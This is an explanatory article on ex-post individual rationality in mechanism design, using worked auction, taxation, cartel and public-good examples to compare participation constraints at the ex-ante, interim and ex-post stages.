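# Ex-post individual rationality: mechanisms whose players can walk away once the outcome is known

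## The three moments at which a player can judge a mechanism

Ex-post individual rationality is a requirement in mechanism design, the part of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for joint decisions among people with private information, such as who gets an item, whether to build a bridge, or at what price a buyer and a seller trade. Rules meet the requirement if no participant would have done better by staying out, judged once all the facts are known. Economists also use weaker versions, in which participants make the same comparison earlier, with less information. A seller with one item and two potential buyers can collect twice as much under the weakest version as in an ordinary auction that nobody ever regrets entering.

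### A sale to one of two bidders

Suppose a seller has one item and two interested bidders. Each bidder knows what the item is worth to her but not what it is worth to the other. Economists call this private information the bidder's type. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (the unit could be a thousand dollars). The seller also knows how the values are distributed, but not the values themselves. If she knew the values, she would have little to design, since she could pick the bidder with the higher value and name a price.

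A mechanism is the set of rules that the seller fixes in advance to determine the outcome (here, who gets the item) and the payments, based on what the bidders report or do. In a lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Roger Myerson, one of the field's founders, defined it as "a plan for how social decisions should depend on people's reported information". A bidder's payoff is the value of the item if she gets it, minus whatever she pays. Her outside option is what she gets by not taking part, which here is zero because she receives no item and pays nothing.

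*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) also sets every outside option to zero, in a market with many buyers and sellers. This is less restrictive than it looks, because one can measure payoffs relative to the player's starting position. In an example from Cavallo's *Efficient Mechanisms with Risky Participation*, an owner values his good at 0.4. If he gives it up, his payoff is −0.4 before any payment, so a final payoff of zero or more means he did at least as well as by keeping the good.

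In the second-price auction, a well-known mechanism for the two bidders, each submits a sealed bid, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays the lower bid. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) explains why each bidder should bid her value. Suppose a bidder's value is 0.7. Bidding 0.5 instead affects her payoff only when the other bid is between 0.5 and 0.7, and then she loses an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Bidding 0.9 affects her payoff only when the other bid is between 0.7 and 0.9, and then she wins but pays more than the item is worth to her.

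A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each player's best choice. The second-price auction is "dominant-strategy" incentive compatible, meaning that truth is best whatever the other bidder does. The weaker, "Bayesian" form requires only that truth is best on average, given the player's beliefs about the others and assuming that they also tell the truth.

An incentive-compatible mechanism may still not be worth joining. If the seller added a flat charge of 10 to everyone's bill, a bidder who could not leave the auction would still do best to bid her value, since nothing she bids changes the charge. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* states the general rule that adding a payment that does not depend on a player's own report does not change her incentive to be truthful. A mechanism can also leave no one worse off without being incentive compatible. If the winner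 pays her own bid and both bidders bid their values, neither loses or gains anything, so each has a reason to bid less than her value. A designer therefore needs a separate condition for participation, and has to decide at what moment to apply it.

### Ex ante, interim, ex post

The three usual moments go back to Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*. They distinguished six concepts of efficiency, according to the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare and whether one takes incentive constraints into account. The same stages apply to participation.

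The payoff u₁(v₁, v₂) is what bidder 1 ends up with when the values are v₁ and v₂ and both bidders play their best strategies. The symbol E means an average over whatever the bidder does not yet know. Bidder 2's conditions are the same with the roles swapped.

Ex ante, the bidder does not know even her own value. She has only the odds. The mechanism is ex-ante individually rational if

E[u₁(v₁, v₂)] ≥ 0, averaging over both values.

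At the interim stage she knows her own value and not the other's. The mechanism is interim individually rational if

E[u₁(v₁, v₂) | v₁] ≥ 0 for every v₁, averaging over v₂ only.

Ex post she knows everything, and no averaging remains. The mechanism is ex-post individually rational if

u₁(v₁, v₂) ≥ 0 for every v₁ and every v₂.

Ex-post individual rationality implies interim individual rationality, because the interim payoff for a given v₁ is an average of ex-post payoffs, and an average of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. Interim individual rationality implies ex-ante individual rationality for the same reason, since the ex-ante payoff is an average of interim payoffs. The converses are false because a positive average can include negative terms.

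The conditions also differ in what a player has to believe to check each one. For the interim condition, she needs beliefs about how the other player's value is distributed, and for the ex-ante condition, she also needs beliefs about her own future value. The ex-post condition involves no probabilities. Bhalgat, Gollapudi and Munagala (2018), in *Optimal Auctions via the Multiplicative Weight Method*, consider this an advantage because a buyer will take part even if she knows nothing about the distribution the designer assumed.

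Another way to read the conditions is as deadlines for dropping out. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) puts it like this: under the interim version, service providers decide before the auction starts, and under the ex-post version they may still opt out at the very end, when the customer comes to recruit them. (Whether to model that exit as an actual move in the game is a further choice.)

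"Everything" is ambiguous because a mechanism may itself toss coins. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) requires a nonnegative *expected* payoff, averaged over the coin tosses, for every fixed set of bids by the other buyers, and *Mechanism Design* does the same for randomized mechanisms. Bhalgat and colleagues require a nonnegative payoff for every result of the tosses. Suppose a seller offers a lone buyer, who values the item at 0.8, a fifty-fifty chance of getting it for a price of 0.3 that he owes either way. He gains 0.1 on average, which satisfies the looser requirement, but half the time he pays 0.3 and gets nothing. The seller can fix this by charging 0.6 only when the buyer gets the item. The auctions for the two bidders use no coin tosses except to break ties, and the two requirements agree there.

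### Two auctions with the same average payoff

In the second-price auction, no bidder ever loses money. The winner pays the other's bid, which is below her value, and the loser pays nothing. The auction is ex-post individually rational, so it is also interim and ex-ante individually rational.

In a second-price auction between two bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a bidder with value v wins when the other's value x is below v, and then gains v − x. Averaged over x, her gain is v²/2, so a bidder with value 0.8 expects 0.32. Before she knows her value, she expects the average of v²/2, which is 1/6. The seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. Together, the bidders and the seller expect 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also the average of the higher value. This is the largest total possible, because the item always goes to the bidder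 who values it more.

Now let the seller run an all-pay auction instead: the higher bid wins, but both bidders pay what they bid. In equilibrium a bidder with value v bids v²/2. To see why, suppose the other bidder follows this rule, and suppose a bidder with value v bids as if her value were z. She wins with probability z and pays z²/2 for certain, so she expects vz − z²/2, and this is largest at z = v. (The bidders in this auction do not literally report their values, but one can imagine a program that takes each value and submits the bid of v²/2. This is the idea behind the revelation principle, the theorem that allows economists to study truthful mechanisms without losing generality.)

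At z = v the bidder expects v² − v²/2 = v²/2, the same as in the second-price auction. Klemperer explains why. In any equilibrium, a bidder's expected payoff rises with her value at a rate equal to her probability of winning. In both auctions the higher value wins, so that probability is v, and a bidder with value 0 expects nothing. A bidder with value v therefore expects the integral of the win probability from 0 to v, which is v²/2. The seller's average revenue is also the same, 1/3.

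A risk-neutral bidder who judges at the interim stage therefore has no reason to prefer one auction to the other, but she may well have one once the outcome is known. A bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.32 in the all-pay auction whether she wins or loses. She wins four times in five and gains 0.48, and one time in five she loses the auction and is down 0.32. Unless someone's value is exactly zero, every all-pay auction has one loser who would have done better by not taking part, and who would refuse to pay if she could.

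Sometimes the seller can fix this by moving payments from the states in which a bidder loses to those in which she wins. If each bidder bids v/2 and only the winner pays her bid (a first-price auction), a bidder with value v again expects v × (v − v/2) = v²/2, and she never ends up below zero. Bhalgat and colleagues note that this conversion is possible in several settings, the notable exception being when buyers are limited in what they can pay. For example, a bidder with value 0.8 and only 0.35 in the bank can afford her all-pay bid of 0.32, but not the first-price bid of 0.40. Charging losers spreads a bidder's expected payment over more states, and for a buyer who is short of cash this can be the only way to make a bid that reflects her value.

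### An entry fee for bidders who do not yet know their values

Both auctions assume that bidders know their values when they arrive, but people often sign up before they do. In Cavallo's example, two software companies agree to develop a web technology two years before the Olympic Games for which they intend it, when neither knows the best way to use it or what it will be worth.

Suppose the seller of the single item approaches her two bidders at such an early moment. She offers a second-price auction with an entry fee of 1/6 each, which they agree to now and owe whatever happens. The fee equals each bidder's expected gain from the auction, so each expects exactly zero overall, which is just enough to make the offer ex-ante individually rational. The seller's expected revenue rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + 2 × 1/6 = 2/3, the whole expected surplus. The fee doesn't change the bidders' incentive to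 bid truthfully, so the item still goes to the one who values it more.

This construction is standard. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) proves that in second-price auctions generally, a fee equal to the bidder's expected payoff leaves every bidder with zero on average and gives the seller the full surplus. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) sets the entry fee the same way and computes revenue as the fees plus the expected selling price. Le and colleagues find something similar when the seller also has private information. In trade between one buyer and one seller, moving from interim to ex-ante participation lets the designer raise the expected charge on each of them by the entire expected gain from trade.

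Then the bidders learn their values. One with value v expects v²/2 − 1/6, which is negative if v is below 1/√3, or about 0.577, so more than half of all bidders now regret the deal. A bidder with value 0.3, for example, has committed 0.167 to enter an auction from which she expects to gain 0.045. After the auction, the loser is always worse off by the fee, and the winner is worse off too unless her value exceeds the other's by at least 1/6. In about 31 per cent of cases (11 in 36), both bidders end up worse off than if they had not taken part.

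| Rules of the sale | Bidder's payoff, ex ante | Bidder's payoff, interim (value v) | Worst payoff, ex post | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 1/6 | v²/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| First-price auction | 1/6 | v²/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All-pay auction | 1/6 | v²/2 | close to −1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second-price auction with a fee of 1/6 | 0 | v²/2 − 1/6 | −1/6 | 2/3 |

The cut-off of 0.577 assumes that the other bidder has also paid the fee. If both could refuse the fee after learning their values, low-value bidders would stay away, which would make the auction more attractive to the rest. A bidder at the new cut-off wins only if the other has stayed away, and then she pays only the fee. She breaks even when v² = 1/6, so the cut-off is about 0.408. The seller's expected revenue would be about 0.41, more than in the plain auction but well below 2/3, and one time in six neither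 bidder would enter and the item would go unsold. Most of the seller's gain from the fee comes from having bidders sign before they learn their values.

How far the ex-ante condition can be relied on also depends on the bidders' attitude to risk. A bidder who cares only about averages would accept an expected payoff of exactly zero. Cavallo points to evidence that people often care about more than averages, and uses a simple model in which a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size. With a fee of 1/6, expected gains equal expected losses, so a bidder with any λ above 1 would decline. He also expects that a mechanism which takes the bidders' entire expected surplus will lead to more "participation regret" in practice, and proposes an alternative that shares the expected surplus equally, which would give the two bidders and the seller 2/9 each.

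He also defines an intermediate condition, under which the mechanism must be worth joining for a player who does not yet know her own value, whatever the others' values are. The flat fee fails this condition. A bidder who has yet to learn her own value expects to gain only 0.005 from the auction against a rival whose value is 0.9, far less than the 0.167 she owes. His surplus-extracting mechanism, applied to this sale, amounts to a second-price auction with a fee of (1 − x)²/2, where x is the rival's reported value. The fee is 0.005 against a rival with value 0.9 and 0.5 against a rival with value 0. It still averages 1/6, and the seller still collects the entire surplus. There are therefore more than three possible moments, since a player might learn others' values before her own.

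### When players commit

Different players can also commit at different moments. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, study a buyer who learns her information before the seller learns his. When each player's value depends only on that player's own information, Liu, Lu and Shi find a mechanism that always produces the efficient trade, needs no outside money and is incentive compatible. It is individually rational at the interim stage for the buyer and ex ante for the seller. The seller therefore commits before learning his cost, and may then find that he expects to lose from the deal.

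Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, had already asked how the timing of commitment interacts with private information to limit what people can achieve by contract. An early commitment can be very valuable, as the entry fee shows, but only if it holds when the news turns out to be bad. The inequalities describe whether a player would accept the deal at each moment. They don't settle whether it is enough that she was willing when she signed, or whether she must still be willing when she learns what the item is worth to her, or even when the bill arrives.

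## Taxes and auction payments as imposed reactions

An imposed reaction is a payment or allocation that follows from a rule the designer set in advance and that takes effect without the player's further agreement. Income taxes are imposed reactions because a person decides how much to earn, and a schedule the government has already published determines the tax. Payments in an all-pay auction are too, because the rules turn each bid into a payment, so the bidder has no decision left to make when the bill arrives.

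### Announcing a rule instead of a move

In a Stackelberg game, which dates from a 1934 study of markets with two firms, one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) responds. In the inverse or reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a function of the follower's move. For example, a government announces the tax T(y) it will collect at each income y, and a person then chooses how much to earn. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the general theory to the Soviet mathematician Yuri Germeier, who in 1971 published a theorem on how much the leader can guarantee himself in such a game. Economists independently arrived at the same setup in those years, in work on income taxes and insurance.

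A leader who can announce a function of the follower's move has much more power than one who can only announce a move. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) illustrates this with two players who each choose a number and want to minimize a cost. If the leader chooses l and the follower chooses f, the leader's cost is (f − 5)² + l², so she would like f to be 5 and l to be 0. The follower's cost is l² + f² − l·f. If the leader announces a number, the follower's best response is half of it, so her best announcement is 2. He then chooses 1, and the costs are 20 for her and 3 for him.

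Suppose the leader announces the rule l = 2f − 10 instead. The follower's cost becomes 3f² − 30f + 100, which is lowest at f = 5. He chooses 5, so the rule sets l to 0. The leader's cost falls to zero and the follower's is 25. The rule works because he has to choose a number. If he could leave the game at a cost below 25, he would. Groot and colleagues note that contract theory accounts for this with a participation constraint, or "bail-out option", and that the constraint does not directly appear in reverse Stackelberg games as control engineers formulate them for problems like road tolls and electricity prices.

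### Truthful mechanisms as price lists

According to the taxation principle, a truthful mechanism for one player is equivalent to a menu, a list of outcomes with a price on each. A truthful auction therefore differs only superficially from a tax schedule, even though people report their values only in the auction. Peter Hammond and Roger Guesnerie worked on the principle for large economies, and *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals* (2026) relies on Jean-Charles Rochet's 1985 version.

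To see why it holds, take a truthful mechanism with a single player, and suppose that two reports lead to the same outcome but to different payments, say 3 and 5. A player whose true report leads to the payment of 5 would do better to send the other one, so the mechanism would not be truthful. Each outcome x therefore has one price, T(x). Her true report must also lead to the outcome with the largest value minus price, because otherwise she would send the report that leads to the outcome she prefers. Conversely, given any price list, a mechanism that asks the player for her type and picks the best entry for that type is truthful, because she has no reason to misreport.

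With several players, each faces her own list of outcomes and prices. The other players' reports can change the prices on her list, but her own report cannot. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) explains this for auctions of many items. In the second-price auction, a bidder's list has two entries: get nothing and pay 0, or get the item and pay the rival's bid.

Soviet control theorists found the same result separately. Under the "fair play principle", which Vladimir Burkov formulated in 1969, a planner gives each subordinate the plan that would suit him best if his report were true. According to Novikov, Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy exactly when the planner chooses each subordinate's plan in this way from a set that the subordinate's own report cannot change.

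One can also read the all-pay auction as a tax schedule. If the rival bids half the square of her value, a bid of z²/2 wins with probability z. The bidder thus faces the schedule T(z) = z²/2, which is convex, so each additional percentage point of probability costs more than the one before. *Searchable Menus* (2026), which treats an income tax as a menu ordered by earnings, defines a progressive tax as a convex one. The seller can charge a bidder without knowing her value, much as the tax authority in *Fair Commodity Taxation* (2026) sees what someone bought but not who bought it or why.

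To satisfy the participation constraint, a price list must include an entry at which the player gets nothing and pays nothing. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) adds this entry to every menu for this reason.

But the timing of the player's choice from the list matters. A truthful bid in the second-price auction picks the better entry for every possible rival bid, so the bidder never does worse than she would with the free entry. An all-pay bidder can also get a free entry by bidding zero, but she has to choose before she knows her rival's bid.

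### What the free entry takes from the designer

If the designer can leave out the free entry, truthfulness does not limit what she can collect. Grüner (2023), in *Freedom*, reports a remark by the economist Tilman Börgers that a seller who faces no participation constraint could keep the good and still demand infinite payments from the buyer. The reaction function is then constant, so whatever the buyer reports, the buyer gets no item and a bill for, say, a million. Like any flat charge, this leaves the mechanism incentive compatible. In the sale to two bidders, by contrast, even the ex-ante constraint limited the seller to 2/3.

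A head tax, which takes the same sum from every resident, is a familiar example of a constant reaction. Suppose a job pays 100 and the effort is as bad for the worker as losing 80. Under an income tax of 30 per cent she would keep only 70, so she turns the job down and avoids the tax. The gain of 20 is lost, and the government collects nothing. Under a head tax of 30 she takes the job, because she owes the 30 either way. The government collects its money, but she ends up with 100 − 80 − 30 = −10, which is worse than if she had neither worked nor paid. The entry fee of 1/6 is in effect a head tax on bidders.

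| Payment | What triggers it | How to owe nothing | Can the payer avoid it once she knows the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tax | Being a resident | Leave the country | No |
| Income tax | Earning | Earn nothing | No, she has already earned the income |
| All-pay bid | Bidding | Bid zero | No, even if she lost |
| First-price bid | Bidding and winning | Bid zero, or lose | Losers owe nothing, and the winner is glad to pay |

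Whether the income tax in this example passes the ex-post test depends on the outside option. If zero earnings carry zero tax, a worker who knows what a job pays and how much effort it takes never ends up worse off than if she had not worked, so the tax passes when the alternative is not working. It fails when the alternative is working untaxed, which everyone who pays the tax would prefer. In practice the government does not let her keep the wage and refuse the tax. Whether it is entitled to require the tax is a separate question, which depends largely on how to pay for public goods.

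### Adding a last move to the all-pay auction

Suppose the all-pay auction has one more step. After the seller announces who won and what each bidder owes, each bidder may accept or refuse the outcome. A bidder who refuses pays nothing and gives up the item if she won it.

The winner accepts, since she bid less than her value. The loser refuses, because she would pay and receive nothing. Only the winner pays, and she pays her own bid, so the auction becomes a first-price auction.

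If bidders still bid v²/2, the seller's expected revenue would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. But losers now pay nothing, so the old bids are no longer the best ones. Against a rival who still bids v²/2, the best bid is v/3, so a bidder with value 0.3 should bid 0.1 instead of 0.045. The rival has similar reasons to change her bid.

In the equilibrium of the first-price auction, each bidder bids half her value, v/2. If her rival does so, a bidder who bids as if her value were z wins with probability z and pays z/2 when she wins. Her expected payoff is z(v − z/2), which is largest at z = v. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) gives the general rule that the all-pay bid equals the first-price bid times the probability of winning, so the all-pay bid here is v/2 × v = v²/2.

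The seller's expected revenue is again 1/3, and it varies less from one sale to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the first-price auction against 0.21 in the all-pay auction. For a bidder with a given value, the payment varies more in the first-price auction, where she pays either half her value or nothing, than in the all-pay auction, where she always pays the same amount. *Revenue Variance Minimization* (2024) finds more generally that the all-pay rule minimizes the variance of each bidder's payment but not that of the seller's revenue.

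The right to refuse also removes an opportunity for manipulation. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng 2025) studies buyers who register fake extra bidders. In an all-pay auction where the number of bidders is public, a bidder with a low value bids less when she sees more competitors, because she is more likely to pay for nothing. With values uniform between 0 and 1, a third bidder lowers the bid of anyone whose value is below 3/4 (at a value of 0.3, from 0.045 to 0.018). A buyer can therefore add a fake bidder who bids nothing and have a better chance of winning at the same price. In a first-price auction, adding a fake bidder hurts the buyer, because rivals who see more competitors bid more.

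The same last move does far more damage to the second-price auction with a fee of 1/6. Suppose the bidders still bid their values, which remains a best strategy. The loser refuses to pay the fee. With probability 11/36, the winner also regrets entering and refuses to pay, so the item goes unsold. The seller's expected revenue falls from 2/3 to about 0.31, which is less than she would have earned with no fee. She cannot make up for the lost payments by collecting more from winners, as she could in the all-pay auction.

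A mechanism that fails the ex-post test therefore works as written only if something blocks or punishes refusal. Sometimes players can't recover what they have already spent. *Open vs. Sealed* gives the example of "searchers", traders who compete for profitable transactions on a blockchain and may spend computing effort and fees that nobody refunds if they lose. In other cases the seller holds a deposit, or a court enforces the bid. Where neither is available, bidders may renege, which Zeng mentions as a reason to require ex-post individual rationality. The designer may also let players refuse but make them worse off if they do.

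### Collecting from people who buy nothing

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, ask how a seller should act when a sale to one buyer harms the others. They open with the case of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. Maintaining a working arsenal would have cost more than 5 billion dollars a year by one estimate. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but badly wanted to keep them from spreading. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In 1994 it received 350 million dollars of American economic aid, another 350 million towards dismantling and a further 200 million from President Clinton, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about 900 million dollars of Ukrainian debt.

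In this model, the seller announces a mechanism and each buyer decides whether to take part. She cannot collect money from a buyer who stays out or "dump" the object on him, but she can choose who gets it instead. In the mechanism that maximizes her revenue, she commits that if he stays out, she will sell it to the buyer he fears most.

Suppose countries A and B have no use for a weapon, and country C values it at 2. If C gets it, A and B each suffer a harm of 5. An ordinary sale to C brings in 2. The seller can earn more by announcing that C gets the weapon if either A or B alone refuses to take part, and that nobody gets it if everyone takes part and pays. A and B will then each pay up to 5, so the seller collects 10 (less a cent or so from each, to make taking part strictly better) and keeps the weapon. In the general version with complete information, she collects from each buyer the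 harm he would suffer if the object went to the rival he most fears. She sells only if the object is worth more to some buyer than the total harm to the others, and then she also collects the difference.

A and B end up at −5, but would have been at 0 without the seller. The mechanism still satisfies the participation constraint, even ex post, because they would also have ended up at −5 by refusing. Normally the outside option is fixed, and the analyst measures the mechanism against it. Here the designer sets the outside option, so the constraint gives the player little protection.

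If all three countries boycott the auction, nobody pays and nobody gets the weapon, which leaves A and B better off. But C would then gain by taking part, because the rules offer a lone participant the weapon for slightly less than its value to that country. Jehiel and colleagues find that no such agreement is stable if the buyers cannot pay each other. They think it likely that the United States and Russia would collude, but find it hard to imagine a credible deal in which the United States pays potential buyers of fissionable material not to buy.

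The threat also works when the buyers have private information. In another example, each of two buyers has a value for the object that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the harm he would cause the other by owning it. The seller does best to sell to the buyer with the higher value, but only if that value is above 3/4. Without the harm, the minimum value would be 1/2. Each buyer pays at least 3/8, so in the 9 cases out of 16 where neither value reaches 3/4, she sells nothing and still collects 3/4 in total. Her expected revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11, which is more than the object could be worth to either buyer.

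A buyer whose value is below 3/4 is indifferent in advance between taking part and staying out. If he takes part, he pays 3/8 and expects a harm of 1/8, since the other buyer gets the object one time in four and then does an average harm of 1/2. If he stays out, the other buyer gets it for certain, and he expects a harm of 1/2. He may well regret taking part if the other buyer turns out to have a high value and gets the object anyway, because he has then paid 3/8 and suffered a harm he could have suffered without paying. So the threat in this example secures participation only at the interim stage, and a buyer who could refuse his payment at the end would do so.

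All this depends on the seller being able to commit to her threats. If a buyer stays out, she has to give the object to the other buyer and, in the version with private information, collect nothing from anyone. She would rather reopen talks, and buyers who expect her to do so have less reason to pay. Jehiel and colleagues assume that she can commit, but acknowledge that carrying out her threats may not be in her interest when the time comes. The model therefore fits Ukraine only loosely. Jehiel and colleagues observe that destroying the weapons was a credible commitment not to sell them, but it is less clear that Ukraine could ever credibly threaten to sell them to the buyer that each superpower feared most.

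Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, show that such threats weaken when the people making them can change their minds. In their model, a group of insiders, such as the signatories of a climate agreement, deals repeatedly with outsiders, and no court enforces agreements. If the insiders negotiate only once, at the start, they can extract everything above the lowest payoff that each outsider could receive in any equilibrium, by threatening to switch to that equilibrium against anyone who does not pay. If they renegotiate every period, their threats and promises last only until the next negotiation, because they would then drop a punishment that no longer suited them. They may still be able to extort payments within a period, though Miller and Watson also analyse a version that rules this out.

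One response is to define the right to refuse more strictly. In Grüner's model of personal freedom, a person who rejects a proposal is entitled to what she would get if everyone acted independently. He points out that a weaker right, which only lets people stay out while the others carry on with the mechanism, would allow more outcomes, and that his version protects people against collective punishment by participants. Under the strict version, A and B would compare their payments with what would happen if the seller had no mechanism, and she could no longer use C's purchase to punish refusal.

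### What a refusal reveals

Even if everyone returns to the old situation after a refusal, it may not be quite the old situation, because the others have learned something about the person who refused. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, study two firms that consider forming a cartel. If either refuses, they compete as before, each choosing how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 0.7, while firm 2's cost is either 0.65 or 1, with equal odds, and only firm 2 knows which. (At a cost of 1 it produces nothing.)

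Without a cartel proposal, a low-cost firm 2 earns about 0.0131. Suppose that everybody expects firm 2 to accept a proposal whatever its cost is, and that firm 1 would take a refusal as a sign of high cost. After a refusal, firm 1 raises its output from 0.121 to 0.15 because it believes it has the market to itself, and the low-cost firm 2 earns only 0.01. Firm 2 will therefore accept any cartel that leaves it more than 0.01, which is almost a quarter less than it earns without a proposal.

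This result depends on what firm 1 would believe after an unexpected refusal, and the standard equilibrium concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, puts few limits on such beliefs. The concept does require firms to act in their own interest after the refusal. Celik and Peters contrast this with a model of Myerson's in which the mechanism can instruct the firm that accepted to flood the market and drive the refuser's profit to zero. Their approach excludes such an instruction because it would hurt the firm that carried it out.

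Firm 1 has no private information, so its own refusal reveals nothing. To make refusal less attractive to firm 1, a designer has to use firm 2's secret. Celik and Peters design a cartel that a low-cost firm 2 accepts and a high-cost firm 2 rejects, so firm 2's decision reveals its cost to firm 1. If firm 1 refuses, it earns 0.0225 against a high-cost rival and about 0.0069 against a low-cost one. The average is 0.01472, compared with 0.01474 when firm 1 doesn't know its rival's cost. Firm 1 will therefore accept a slightly worse deal, one that would be impossible if both types of firm 2 always accepted. The example proves that a mechanism may need some players to reject it, but the difference is less than 0.2 per cent, which gives no reason to think that much money is at stake.

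Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, get the same effect without anyone rejecting the mechanism. Before deciding whether to take part, each player sends a message about her private information to a device that stores it. If everyone accepts, the device releases nothing. If anyone vetoes the mechanism, the device publishes what it holds, perhaps in a deliberately vague form, and the players return to the old game with this information. In the cartel example, firm 2 would deposit its cost, and firm 1 would know that a veto would make that cost public. Firm 1's expected profit after a veto would again be 0.01472, but now both types of firm 2 can accept.

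A vague release can be a little harsher. If the device always reports "probably low" when firm 2's cost is low, and a third of the time when that cost is high, firm 1's expected profit after a veto falls to about 0.01469.

Balzer and Schneider prove that with such a device the designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that every type of every player accepts. The threat never has to be carried out, and it doesn't affect anyone's incentives inside the mechanism. The device works only if the stored information is released after a veto and the players cannot commit to ignoring it. They suggest that ordinary institutions can serve as such a device. A party to a lawsuit can instruct her attorney to release part of what she knows only if settlement talks fail, and a politician can leak a story to a journalist who needs time to check it.

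## The case for compelling participation

A worker cannot undo her decision to take a job when the tax bill arrives, because the state is taxing income she has already earned. Defenders of this power argue that some goods would not be provided if people could refuse to pay. A buyer who walks away from a private sale gives up the item, but a resident who refuses to pay for a flood barrier is still protected if enough of her neighbours pay. Economists call such a good non-excludable, because nobody can withhold it from people who don't pay, and they call the resident a free rider. Since every neighbour can reason as she does, the town may end up with no barrier, even if each of them would gladly pay a share to have one. On this view, the state should choose projects by the total value they create and make everyone contribute, even though some people will lose on some projects.

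### A footbridge that two of three residents regret

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have to decide whether to build a footbridge and split its cost of 90 equally. The bridge is worth 70 to Alice, 25 to Bob and 10 to Carol, or 105 in total, so building it is efficient. But the town council does not know these values. If it asked, Alice would have reason to exaggerate hers, and Carol would have reason to claim that the bridge would harm her.

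The Clarke tax, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, removes these incentives. Osborne and Rubinstein explain it in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023). Each resident reports what the bridge is worth to her after she has paid her share of 30. The true figures are 40 for Alice, −5 for Bob and −20 for Carol. The council builds if the sum is positive, and here it is 15. A resident pays an extra tax only if she is pivotal, meaning that her report changes the decision. The tax equals the net loss this change causes the others. Without Alice's report the sum would be −25, so she pays 25. Without Bob's it would be 20, and without Carol's 35. The council would build in either case, so neither of them pays extra.

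| Resident | Value of the bridge | Share of the cost | Extra tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Bob | 25 | 30 | 0 | −5 |
| Carol | 10 | 30 | 0 | −20 |

None of them can do better by lying. Any report from Alice above 25 leads to the same bridge and the same tax, and with any lower report she would lose her gain of 15. Carol could stop the bridge by reporting a loss of 35 or more, but she would then owe 35 for changing the decision, to avoid a loss of 20. Bob would have to pay 20 to stop it, which is also more than he stands to lose.

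The mechanism fails the ex-post test, because Bob and Carol would both have done better with no bridge and no payments. The three payoffs add up to −10, because the bridge creates 15 of value but 25 leaves the group as tax. The residents gain as a group only if that money does some good elsewhere. The council can't simply return the tax to them, because that can give people a reason to misreport. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two people split the tax revenue equally. One gains 1 from the project and the other reports 10. If the first reports −8 instead of 1, the project still goes ahead, but the other person becomes pivotal and owes 8. The first person receives half of that and ends up with 5 instead of 1.

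If Bob and Carol could refuse to pay, Alice would have to pay the whole 90 for a bridge that is worth 70 to her, so she would refuse too. The council could instead drop the equal shares and charge each resident the lowest value she could have reported and still got the bridge, given the others' reports. Alice would pay 55, because the others value the bridge at 35 in total. Bob would pay 10 and Carol nothing. Everyone would gain, and truthful reporting would still be best, but the council would collect only 65 of the 90 that the bridge costs.

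Kuzmics and Steg (2016), in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, work out which mechanisms are possible when payments must cover the cost exactly, truthful reporting must be best whatever the others report, and nobody may end up worse off. Of these, the mechanisms that do most for total welfare fix a price for each resident in advance and build only if everyone's value is at least her own price. If the price is 30 each, the bridge is not built, because Bob and Carol value it at less than that. If the prices are 62 for Alice, 20 for Bob and 8 for Carol, all three accept and it is built. But the council would have to guess these prices before hearing any reports, and at the same prices the bridge would not be built if Alice's value were 10 and Carol's were 70.

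The Clarke tax has drawbacks even for someone who accepts compulsion. If the bridge were worth only 50 to Alice, the net values would be 20, −5 and −20, and the council would not build. Without Carol's report it would have built, so Carol would owe 15 even though there is no bridge. Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a variant for large populations that avoids this. The variant still requires a government with the power to tax. Osborne and Rubinstein also note that adding up money values favours the rich. Two wealthy people who would each pay 100 for a slight benefit outweigh 99 poor people whom the project hurts badly but who could offer only 1 each to stop it, and the wealthy pay no Clarke tax.

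### When leavers keep the benefit

In the footbridge example, a refusal can stop the whole project. Many public goods can be produced in different amounts, so a refusal only reduces the amount a little. Healy (2010), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, studies what a planner can achieve with such goods. The planner proposes an amount of the good and a payment for each person. Anyone may then withhold her payment, and the planner produces whatever the remaining payments can buy. A proposal satisfies "equilibrium participation" if everyone prefers to pay when the others do. This is stricter than ordinary individual rationality, because a person who withholds keeps her money and still enjoys what the others have funded.

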